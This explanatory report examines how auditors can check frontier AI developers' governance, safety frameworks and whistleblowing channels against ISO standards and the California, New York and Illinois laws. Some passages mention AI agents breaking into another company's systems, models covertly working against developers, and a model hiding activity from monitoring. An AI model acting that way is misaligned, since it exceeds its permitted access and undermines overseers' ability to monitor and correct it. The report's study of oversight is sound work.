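# Auditing AI Developers' Governance and Whistleblowing Procedures

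## What a governance audit is and why AI companies are asked to have one

A governance audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an independent check of how the company makes decisions about safety and whether its staff follow its rules. The auditor studies the people and procedures around the models, including who can approve a release, what happens after a worrying test result, and where an engineer can take a concern that her manager has dismissed. Most discussion of these audits is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Such audits are new to these companies, but auditing is a long-established practice, and much of the vocabulary comes from accountancy.

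Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, writes that an auditor evaluates whether something meets predefined criteria. In his example, a financial audit, a certified accounting firm such as KPMG or EY judges whether a company's financial statement follows a recognised accounting standard.

That example has all the parts of an audit. KPMG is the auditor, and its client is the audited company. The accounting standard is the criterion. Invoices, bank records and interviews with finance staff are the evidence, and the signed opinion is the conclusion. Investors and lenders are the users, who rely on the opinion without seeing the evidence.

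An auditor can examine a frontier developer in the same way. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy required the company's board to approve updates to the policy, and an auditor can take that requirement as the criterion. The evidence would be board minutes, dated versions of the policy and interviews with the people who edited it. The auditor might conclude that the board approved every update during the year, or that one update went out before the vote. A regulator, a large customer or the board itself could use that finding.

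Companies and reporters use the word "audit" loosely, and several neighbouring activities pass under the name. The commonest is the model evaluation, in which, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains, researchers give an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. They learn something about the model, for instance that it can find certain kinds of software flaw. They do not learn who at the company read the result, or whether anyone delayed the release because of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of what they call an abstraction error, where the auditor is right about the component she examined and wrong about the risk the company poses as a whole. (Their own usage is wider than NPR's main one: they call any measurement of a model, or of the organisation that operates it, an evaluation.)

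A voluntary review is similar to an audit. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, and deliberately calls this a "review". According to the paper, people typically use "compliance review" when an organisation has imposed the rule on itself and "compliance audit" when the rule is law, and audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance. In a certification, an outside body confirms that a company meets a published standard. Anthropic, for example, is certified to the information security standard ISO 27001. Such a standard may have little to do with what the company has promised about dangerous models.

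### Three questions about a fire drill

A governance auditor spends most of her time on controls, which are specific steps meant to prevent or detect a failure. She has to find out three different things about each one.

Design adequacy is whether a rule would do its job if people followed it, and an auditor can judge much of that at a desk. For example, an office building might require a fire drill twice a year, in which everyone leaves by the stairs and floor wardens count heads in the car park. If the wardens' lists omit visitors and night cleaners, or the plan has no way down for someone in a wheelchair, the design is poor even if staff follow it faithfully.

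Operating effectiveness is whether people carried out a procedure throughout the period under audit. For a weekly fire drill, the auditor asks for the drill log, picks dates from it and compares the wardens' lists with the door records. One well-run drill in the week before her visit is poor evidence about the drills in the rest of the year.

For fire safety, outcome effectiveness means that people would get out of a burning building. An auditor can't establish this from logs. She might time an unannounced evacuation or study what happened in a real alarm, but she would still be extrapolating, because serious fires are rare. Anyone assessing whether a procedure prevents an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

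As with the drill, an auditor can assess the design, operating effectiveness and outcome of a rule that the head of safety must sign off on every model before it goes on sale. The design depends on whether she receives the test results in time and has the power to refuse. For operating effectiveness, the auditor needs a signature for each release, dated before the launch. For the outcome, the auditor asks whether the sign-off has ever made a difference. A year of unbroken approvals could mean either that every model was safe or that nobody felt able to say no.

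On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits. According to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company will have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is a test of operating effectiveness, and an auditor who checks nothing else can give a clean report on a control that was poorly designed.

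### Following the framework, and whether the framework is good enough

Frontier developers have written many of their own rules. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models, typically help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over an AI system. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Schuett notes that the early frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause development and deployment if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. He also points out that a pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge whether the measures are adequate have strong reasons to conclude that they are.

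Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of review of such a document. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough to keep the risks in check. In the terms used for the fire drill, compliance mostly concerns operating effectiveness across the whole policy, and adequacy covers design and outcome.

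Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy, because the company has supplied the criterion itself. Adequacy requires a view on how much risk is acceptable and which safeguards work, and Schuett describes risk assessment for frontier AI as a field where best practices have not yet emerged. But a finding of compliance is only as meaningful as the framework behind it, and the company can rewrite the framework. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (NPR, July 2026) reported on a third-party review that found leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. An auditor who tested only compliance after such a change would be using the looser text, and could correctly find the company fully compliant. The auditor should at least record what the company changed, when, and who approved it.

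### Who runs the controls and who checks them

The board of directors sets the company's strategic priorities, is responsible for overseeing risk and can replace senior executives. Some safety committees are groups of staff who advise management on particular models or risks, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does. Others are committees of the board, made up of directors, and receive reports from lower in the company. The difference matters to an auditor because a staff committee answers to the executives whose plans it may have to oppose.

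An internal audit function is a unit inside the company that evaluates its governance, risk management and controls. Schuett does not use the phrase in its looser sense, which covers any check that a company carries out on itself. The function is distinctive because it is organisationally independent of senior management and its head, usually called the chief audit executive, reports directly to the board or its audit committee.

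The standard model of how these bodies fit together is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. The first line is the teams that provide the product and are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI developer, these would be the researchers and engineers who train and ship models. The second line, such as a risk or compliance team, gives the first line expertise and support but also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, stays out of core operations and tells the board how well the other two are working. According to Schuett, a chief risk officer reports how much risk there is, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust those reports.

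The model has critics, but most listed companies have adopted it, and it is especially common in finance. Based on public information in 2024, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have adopted it or set up an internal audit function, though he acknowledges that some might have had such structures under other names. The White House Accord now commits its signatories to four "layers" that look much like the model.

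| Role | Three Lines Model | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Run the controls | First line: teams that build and provide the product | Layer one: internal controls on models in training and deployment |
| Support and challenge those teams | Second line: risk, compliance and similar staff | No separate layer |
| Check from inside | Third line: internal audit, independent of management | Layer two: an internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems get fixed |
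| Check from outside | External auditors and supervisory authorities, beyond the three lines | Layer three: an independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Receive the reports | The board, typically through its audit committee | Layer four: an independent committee of the board |

The resemblance is weakest for the internal team. The wording that Republic World quotes does not put this team outside the executives' chain of command, and that independence is what defines the third line. A team that must also make sure problems get fixed may end up assessing its own work.

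All of these reports travel through official channels, where someone can soften them on the way up. Whistleblowing gives staff a way around this. An employee who suspects wrongdoing or danger can report it internally to a manager, a hotline or the board, report it to a regulator, or go public, usually through the press. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, while the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer if she speaks up. He proposes internal audit as her contact point because it is independent of management but still part of the company, so sensitive technical details stay inside. She has to believe in that independence, though, and Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors.

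A whistleblowing channel is itself a control, so the auditor can ask the fire-drill questions about it. It can also affect her other findings. Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they had kept from upper management, but they also list employee self-censorship as a practical obstacle.

### What outsiders and directors cannot see

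The case for governance audits rests on a gap in information. According to Homewood and colleagues, the people who implement a safety framework know more about how it works in practice than almost everyone else. That includes customers, governments and rival developers, but also the company's own directors, senior managers and employees on unrelated projects. If a company announces that it tested a model thoroughly before release, few people know enough to dispute it.

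Boards are less able to oversee executives than their legal powers suggest. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them, which may be what the executives think they want to hear. Schuett's example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of its members then had to resign after an outcry inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them and even lied. Schuett advises treating these reports with caution, since many details were not public, and says it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. The episode is evidence that a board's lack of information can have large consequences, but it is weaker evidence that an audit would have given the board the information it lacked.

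Brundage and colleagues think disclosure alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. An auditor can see the confidential material and publish only the judgement. Some lawmakers have reached a similar view. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the logic of California's 2025 frontier AI law, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the power to verify the companies' claims. Three US states have laid the foundation for third-party audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition.

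Another argument for auditing governance is that the findings go out of date more slowly than findings about models. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance about a model decays fast because users find new ways past its safeguards. Decision rights and escalation routes change infrequently, in their view, so an audit of governance stays useful longer and costs less. This is a reasoned estimate that nobody has measured. It is also in tension with Schuett's remark that governance structures at AI developers keep changing, and with the retreat from safety protocols in 2026.

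Audits also have drawbacks. Reviewers take up senior staff's time and may leak secrets, and a mistaken clean report can give everyone a false sense of security. Homewood and colleagues accept these points but answer that banks and other industries with sensitive data have learned to manage them, at least partly.

Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, third-party assessors focused on what models can do and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, and paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. Most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. Gomez and colleagues note that developers also obtain security certifications, but they saw little evidence of outside assurance about company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

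This is still mostly true in late 2026, though outside evaluators have deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The work on safeguards and monitoring is a step towards auditing controls, but none of the four tasks, as ITPro lists them, covers the board, the decision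 to release a model or the treatment of staff who raise concerns. California sued OpenAI that same week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's internal culture put growth ahead of safety, which testing models could not confirm or refute.

Even the narrower work has led to a dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, and a disputed post is weak evidence of what Apollo and OpenAI had agreed.

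The Accord could make these audits more common. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that the signatories had agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of that month, and would aim to have independent board committees review compliance with the Accord by 31 January 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document sets no common auditor or single method of testing, so for now each company can choose who examines it and how.

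## Management standards and what their certificates cover

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own examiner and method, so an auditor has to find her criteria elsewhere. The most readily available source is the management-system standard, a set of requirements for how an organisation manages one area, such as product quality, information security or, since 2023, artificial intelligence. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes these standards and produces those for computing jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

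Such a standard contains few rules about the product itself. A company that follows ISO 27001 has to work out which information security risks it faces, choose controls for them, make people responsible and keep records. It does not have to reach a fixed level of security. The company also carries out regular internal audits, in which someone impartial checks whether staff follow its own rules and the standard's. In regular management reviews, its leaders look at the audit results, recent failures and what has changed, and decide what to improve. If either reveals a nonconformity, which is a requirement the company has not met, the company has to correct it, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked.

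### How a company gets a certificate

A company that wants outside confirmation hires a certification body. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the general rules for these bodies and divides the first audit into two stages. At stage one, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. At stage two, they interview staff and sample records to find out whether people work as the documents describe. Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. A serious nonconformity blocks the certificate until the company has fixed the problem, but for a minor one the auditors can accept a plan to fix it.

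Stage one of the initial audit mainly tests the management system's design, and stage two mainly tests its operation, though the system may be only a few months old by then. The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a calendar year to check part of the system, and they repeat a fuller audit before the certificate expires. The surveillance visits are better evidence that staff kept to the procedures over time.

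### ISO/IEC 42001 on roles, concerns and internal audit

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI products, from a bank with a credit-scoring tool to a frontier developer. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) is an identical national edition and contains the full text. European standards bodies have also adopted the standard, including Slovenia's, which published its version in May 2026 (SIST, 2026).

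The company first sets the scope of its AI management system, which it can limit to one division. "Organization" then means only that division, and "top management" means the people who direct it. An auditor could therefore confirm that top management had done everything the standard requires of it without meeting the chief executive.

Top management must make someone responsible for keeping the management system in line with the standard, and someone responsible for reporting on its performance. Under a control in Annex A, the standard's list of reference controls, the company must also define and allocate AI roles "according to the needs of the organization". The accompanying guidance lists areas that may need a named role, including safety, risk management and human oversight. No clause requires the company to name a person who can stop a release. The closest provision is a control under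 which the company writes a deployment plan and makes sure "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment, but the company decides which requirements are appropriate.

The standard defines a governing body, such as a board of directors, but its main clauses give that body no task. Internal auditors report to "relevant managers", and top management carries out the management review, so a certified developer could go through the whole cycle of audit and review without its directors hearing about it.

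For staff with worries, control A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role in relation to an AI system, at any point in the system's life. The guidance in Annex B describes a good version of that process:

- Reporters can remain confidential or anonymous, and contractors can use the process as well as employees.
- Qualified people handle the reports, with powers to investigate and resolve them.
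- Handlers can escalate a report to management promptly, and they respond within a suitable time.
- Both the reporters and the investigators have effective protection from reprisals.

A company can hold a certificate without doing all of this. It compares the controls it has chosen with the checklist in Annex A and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or excluding each control on the list. A frontier developer would struggle to justify having no reporting process at all. But the bulleted features above are guidance, and a company does not have to document or justify leaving any of them out. A web form that goes straight to the research lead could arguably satisfy the wording of the control, even if most complaints were about the research lead's own releases.

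"Internal audit" also means less here than in Schuett's proposal, because the standard does not require a separate unit. The company must conduct audits at planned intervals, choose auditors who can be objective, and keep the results. An engineer from another team or a consultant could do the work. The audits are still useful because they check whether the system conforms to the standard and to the company's own requirements for it, and whether staff have put it into practice and kept it up.

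The standard defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". This covers both operating effectiveness and something close to outcome effectiveness, but it has a similar limit because the company chooses which results count. If a developer plans to answer every staff concern within thirty days and does so, its process is effective in this sense, even if every answer is a refusal to act.

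### ISO/IEC 42006 and the people who certify

A certificate's reliability also depends on who issued it. Certification bodies can seek accreditation, in which a national authority checks that they are competent and impartial. In India that authority is the National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB), whose *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires applicants to meet both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to add AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025).

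The checklist in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) reproduces many of these rules, and the strictest ones deal with conflicts of interest. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or an "assessment". During an audit, its staff can point out an opportunity for improvement but cannot recommend a specific solution. These rules prevent a certifier from auditing its own work, but they do not remove the pressure that comes from being paid by the company under audit. The general standard does require certifiers to show that commercial pressure has not compromised them.

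The rules on competence are looser. Every auditor needs some ability to apply knowledge of AI, but only the team as a whole must have the required expertise. Its members must together be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system. The checklist's examples of technical fields are computer vision, natural language processing and data mining, and its examples of uses include fraud detection and healthcare. A certification body could satisfy these rules with a team that had never seen a test for biological weapons knowledge or deceptive behaviour. That team might audit a hospital's diagnostic software competently but be unable to tell whether a frontier developer's risk assessment was sound.

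Certifiers must also follow a set method for deciding how long an audit takes. The final draft of the standard, which ISO circulated in January 2025, starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusts for other factors. The choice of scope therefore matters a great deal for a frontier developer, because a narrow scope reduces the number of people counted and so, other things being equal, the time auditors spend on site.

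### ISO 37002 and why nobody can certify against it

The reporting control in ISO/IEC 42001 refers companies to ISO 37002 for more detail. ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems — Guidelines* (ISO, 2021), covers whistleblowing in any kind of organisation and divides the handling of a report into four steps.

1. **Receiving.** The organisation takes in a report, which may be spoken, written or electronic. The whistleblower may be open about her identity, share it only with the recipient, or withhold it.
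2. **Assessing.** Handlers carry out triage, meaning that they sort the report, judge how likely and how severe the harm is, take any preliminary measures and assign the case. They also assess the risk that someone will harm the whistleblower.
3. **Addressing.** The organisation deals with the reported wrongdoing, usually through an investigation, while it supports the whistleblower and protects the people she has named.
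4. **Concluding.** The organisation closes the case.

The definitions suit AI companies fairly well. Wrongdoing means acts or omissions that can cause harm, including future harm, and the examples include breaches of the organisation's own policies and risks to public safety. This would cover an engineer's concern that her company was about to break its safety framework, even if the release were legal. She would need to reasonably believe that her information was true, but she would not have to be right. Former employees and contractors can also be whistleblowers. Harmful treatment includes dismissal and demotion, as well as isolation, poor performance ratings and failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm.

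ISO 37002, however, is guidance. *ISO 37002 Whistleblowing Standards*, from Safecall, which sells whistleblowing hotlines, classes it as a "Type B" standard, one that gives guidelines and contains no requirements to certify against. ISO confirmed the 2021 text on 30 July 2026, and it is still titled *Guidelines*.

An auditor can still use ISO 37002 as a benchmark by comparing a company's whistleblowing channel with each clause and reporting the gaps. If the company has adopted the standard as its own policy, she can also hold the company to it. But no accredited certifier vouches for the result, and nobody has to check again a year later. Outside checks of these channels seem to be rare in any case. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored seven developers on regular third-party audit and certification of their whistleblowing systems. Six received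 zero, and Anthropic received 8 out of 10.

### Compliance standards, internal auditors and prosecutors

ISO 37301, on compliance management, may fit a safety framework better than ISO/IEC 42001 does. It sets requirements, so companies can be certified against it. It defines compliance obligations to include rules a company chooses to follow as well as those the law imposes. A developer could therefore list its safety framework among its obligations, and certifiers would then examine how it keeps track of them. However, a developer that leaves its framework off the list can still obtain the certificate. The standard also gives the governing body duties of its own and requires a process for raising concerns that accepts anonymous reports and protects reporters from retaliation. A companion document, ISO 37302, covers how to evaluate a compliance system's effectiveness, but like ISO 37002 it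 is only guidance.

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in force since January 2025, set out how an internal audit function should work in any industry. The function's head must confirm to the board every year that the function is independent, and an outside assessor must review it at least once every five years. Gomez and colleagues describe how the work would start at a frontier developer, with the head of internal audit drawing up a plan based on the organisation's main risks and the board approving it. The plan could put release decisions and escalation routes ahead of expense claims. An external auditor can use the same standards to judge whether an internal team qualifies as an internal audit function, including the teams that the Accord's signatories have promised to create.

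The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International published a set of best-practice principles for whistleblowing, *Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, in 2022. Like ISO 37002, the principles are recommendations, and they cover much the same ground, including safe channels, proper follow-up and protection from retaliation. An auditor can use them as a second opinion on what a good channel looks like, from an organisation that campaigns for whistleblowers.

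The US Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* is a guide for prosecutors deciding how to treat a company under investigation. Its three main questions are whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. These roughly correspond to design adequacy, operating effectiveness and outcome effectiveness, although resources and authority are partly matters of design.

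The detailed questions are more practical than most clauses in a management standard. Prosecutors ask whether the company has tested that employees know about its hotline and feel comfortable using it, and whether it has followed a report from start to finish to see how the hotline performs. The September 2024 version added questions about risks from the company's use of AI and about its treatment of whistleblowers. An auditor could already put nearly all of the Department's questions to an AI developer, but they have no pass mark because the Department intends prosecutors to judge each company on its circumstances.

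| Document | Subject | Kind | Accredited certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI | Requirements, with optional controls | Yes |
| ISO 37002 | Whistleblowing | Guidance | No |
| ISO 37301 | Compliance | Requirements | Yes |
| ISO 37302 | Evaluating compliance systems | Guidance | No |
| Global Internal Audit Standards | Internal audit functions | Professional requirements | No, but an outside assessment every five years |
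| Transparency International's principles | Whistleblowing | Recommendations | No |
| Justice Department's guidance | Compliance programmes | Questions for prosecutors | No |

### Reading a certificate

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, a US certification body with national accreditation. Two months earlier, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had announced a certificate from Schellman for four named services, including Amazon Bedrock, which offers customers models from several developers. Microsoft has also announced certificates for particular products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Anthropic and AWS received their certificates before the publication of the final version of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets AI-specific rules for certifiers.

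The AWS certificate is evidence only about how Amazon manages Bedrock as a service. A customer who saw it beside the name of another company's model could easily mistake it for evidence about how that company decided the model was safe to release. ISO has a separate set of standards for marks of conformity on AI products.

If a developer holds a certificate for "the development and operation of our chat assistant for business customers", a reader may reasonably conclude that outside auditors visited, sampled some records, and found no serious failure still unresolved in the management system for that assistant. She may also conclude that the company has an AI policy, a process for assessing risk and some form of internal audit. If the team that trains the next model falls outside the scope, she has learned nothing about that team. Treating the certificate as an assessment of the whole company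 would be the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn of.

Whether a certificate provides any evidence about a developer's safety framework depends on whether the framework is part of the company's AI management system, which the certificate will probably not show. Internal auditors must check the system against the company's own requirements for it. If the framework is part of the system, it becomes one of those requirements, and the certifier may sample the evidence that staff followed it. If the framework is a separate policy under a different team, the certifier has little reason to examine it. The reader should ask the company which arrangement it uses and request the statement of applicability, which shows whether the company adopted the control on reporting concerns.

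Someone relying on a certificate will rarely see the audit report. A certificate is a yes-or-no result, so it looks the same for a company with no nonconformities as for one with a dozen minor ones and a plan to fix them. The reader can check the certifier's accreditation, the certificate's date, and whether it is still valid after the latest surveillance visit.

### Questions that no standard settles

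The hardest question for a governance auditor at a frontier developer is who can stop a release, and on what evidence. With the published standards, she can check that the company has assigned responsibilities, but they contain no criteria for whether the right person has the power to stop a release or which test results should oblige that person to use it. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company also sets its own criteria for telling acceptable from unacceptable risks, and "designated management" approves whatever risk remains after the controls are in place. Those managers may be the same people who want the model released quickly.

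Changes to the safety framework are another gap. The standard requires a company to plan any changes it makes to its management system. If a developer planned and documented the removal of a commitment to pause, a certifier would have no grounds to object unless the change broke another requirement.

Whistleblowing cases at AI companies may also depend on a disputed technical judgement. For example, an engineer might report that a model's test results are worse than the release team believes, and the team might reply that she has misread them. ISO 37002 sets out a sequence of steps for handling the report and includes guidance to consider how likely and how severe the harm is. Because the standard is generic, the handler would still need separate rules on who can settle the technical dispute and whether the release waits until it is settled.

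Annual surveillance visits are too infrequent for the pace of AI releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so about three could come out between visits. Auditors check only a sample at each visit, so they may miss a release where someone skipped a step. Gomez and colleagues also note that outside checks mostly miss the period before release, when staff are already using a new model internally. ISO/IEC 42001 could cover that use, since it applies to AI systems that an organisation develops or uses itself, but only if the company includes it in the scope.

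## Laws and codes that require governance procedures or audits

ISO certification is optional, and the company decides how much of its operations the certificate covers. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have taken some of that choice away from frontier developers. Most of their rules require a company to have a procedure, such as a published safety framework or an anonymous reporting channel for staff, and the three states can also fine a company that breaks its own framework. Only Illinois requires a developer to pay for an outside audit. A requirement to have a procedure gives an auditor a criterion to audit against, but it doesn't give the auditor access to the company.

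### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) traces it to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

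Outsiders can't always tell which companies these are, because developers don't have to publish how much computing power they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted two publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That same week, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for laboratory staff, also named Google and Anthropic among the companies that Californian and European rules govern. The two lists differ slightly in scope, and an auditor would settle which companies qualify by asking for the training records.

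A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. Several concern governance, including how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and which internal practices ensure that staff carry out the framework. The company chooses its own approach to each topic, so a framework that lets the chief executive alone decide on releases could meet the requirement, as could one that gives the board a veto.

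The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can still weaken a commitment, but only publicly, which gives the auditor a dated record of what changed and why.

The company must "comply with" its framework, so its own promises become legal duties. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the threshold. The same penalty applies to a materially false or misleading statement about whether the company is following its framework. Because the fines depend on what the company has promised, a cautious legal department has a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely.

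The whistleblowing duties are more specific:

- The company provides a reasonable process through which staff can anonymously report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.
- The person who reported receives a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response.
- Officers and directors receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except any officer or director whom the report accuses.
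- The company either keeps a notice of staff rights on display in every workplace or sends each employee a written notice every year and makes sure that she acknowledges it.

Every frontier developer must give the notice, and none may retaliate or use contracts that stop staff from reporting. Only large frontier developers must provide the channel, the updates and the quarterly reports. A "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

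The law requires a quarterly report to the directors, which goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001 because that standard gives the board no task. The law does not require the directors to act on the report. It also sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, so a company could send the same "still under review" message every month for years.

These rights belong only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers might find logs suggesting that a new model has been hiding its activity from the company's monitoring. Because safety incidents are not part of her job, SB 53 probably gives her no right to the anonymous channel or to monthly updates. As Kodama and Chen explain, a separate California statute protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, including a large developer's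 failure to follow its framework. Her position is weakest if she has found something dangerous that breaks no rule. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure channel and the posting of rights but finds the law inadequate overall.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is an early look at how a company's documents compare with the law. AIWI, a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies, found that OpenAI's 13-page whistleblowing policy includes an anonymous channel that is not restricted to particular employees. The policy does not explicitly commit to monthly updates throughout an investigation, quarterly reports to directors, annual notice of rights or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders, though AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do all of this anyway. The statute requires the company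 to do these things but not to put them in a policy, so an auditor couldn't establish a breach from the policy alone. The auditor would need the messages sent to people who reported concerns and the papers sent to directors.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. The company must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, which mostly means testing models. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual, anonymised account of the covered-employee reports that state officials received and reviewed, which will not include reports that stay inside the company.

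### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments, which align the law with California's, on 27 March 2026.

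The amendments weakened New York's AI safety and transparency bill. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original bill required annual safety reviews and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The amended text lowers these limits to $1 million and $3 million, and requires the company to review its own framework every year instead of conducting the safety review.

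Much of the rest of New York's law closely follows California's SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same ten topics for the framework. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, which Kodama and Chen read as stricter than California's requirement. The company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. An office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive the reports, and the attorney general can sue for penalties.

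To address the uncertainty about who is covered, New York also requires every large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the new office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Illinois will publish a similar list.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and does not require developers to hire an auditor or run an anonymous reporting channel. AI engineers in New York have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The office can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, but whether that power extends to requiring audits is untested.

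### What exactly Illinois will audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) into law on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Large frontier developers must hire a third party to carry out an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares this requirement to the outside audits of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

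The audit under the Illinois Act covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. This is narrower than the audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations" described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). Section 10 requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue a transparency report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoid false statements about any of this. The audit does not cover the duty to report incidents, which is in Section 15, or the whistleblowing duties, which are in Section 20.

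Section 17 lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of the Illinois law, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits of "catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting". The legislators may therefore have believed that the Illinois audit also covered incident reports. No comparable passage suggests that it covers whistleblowing.

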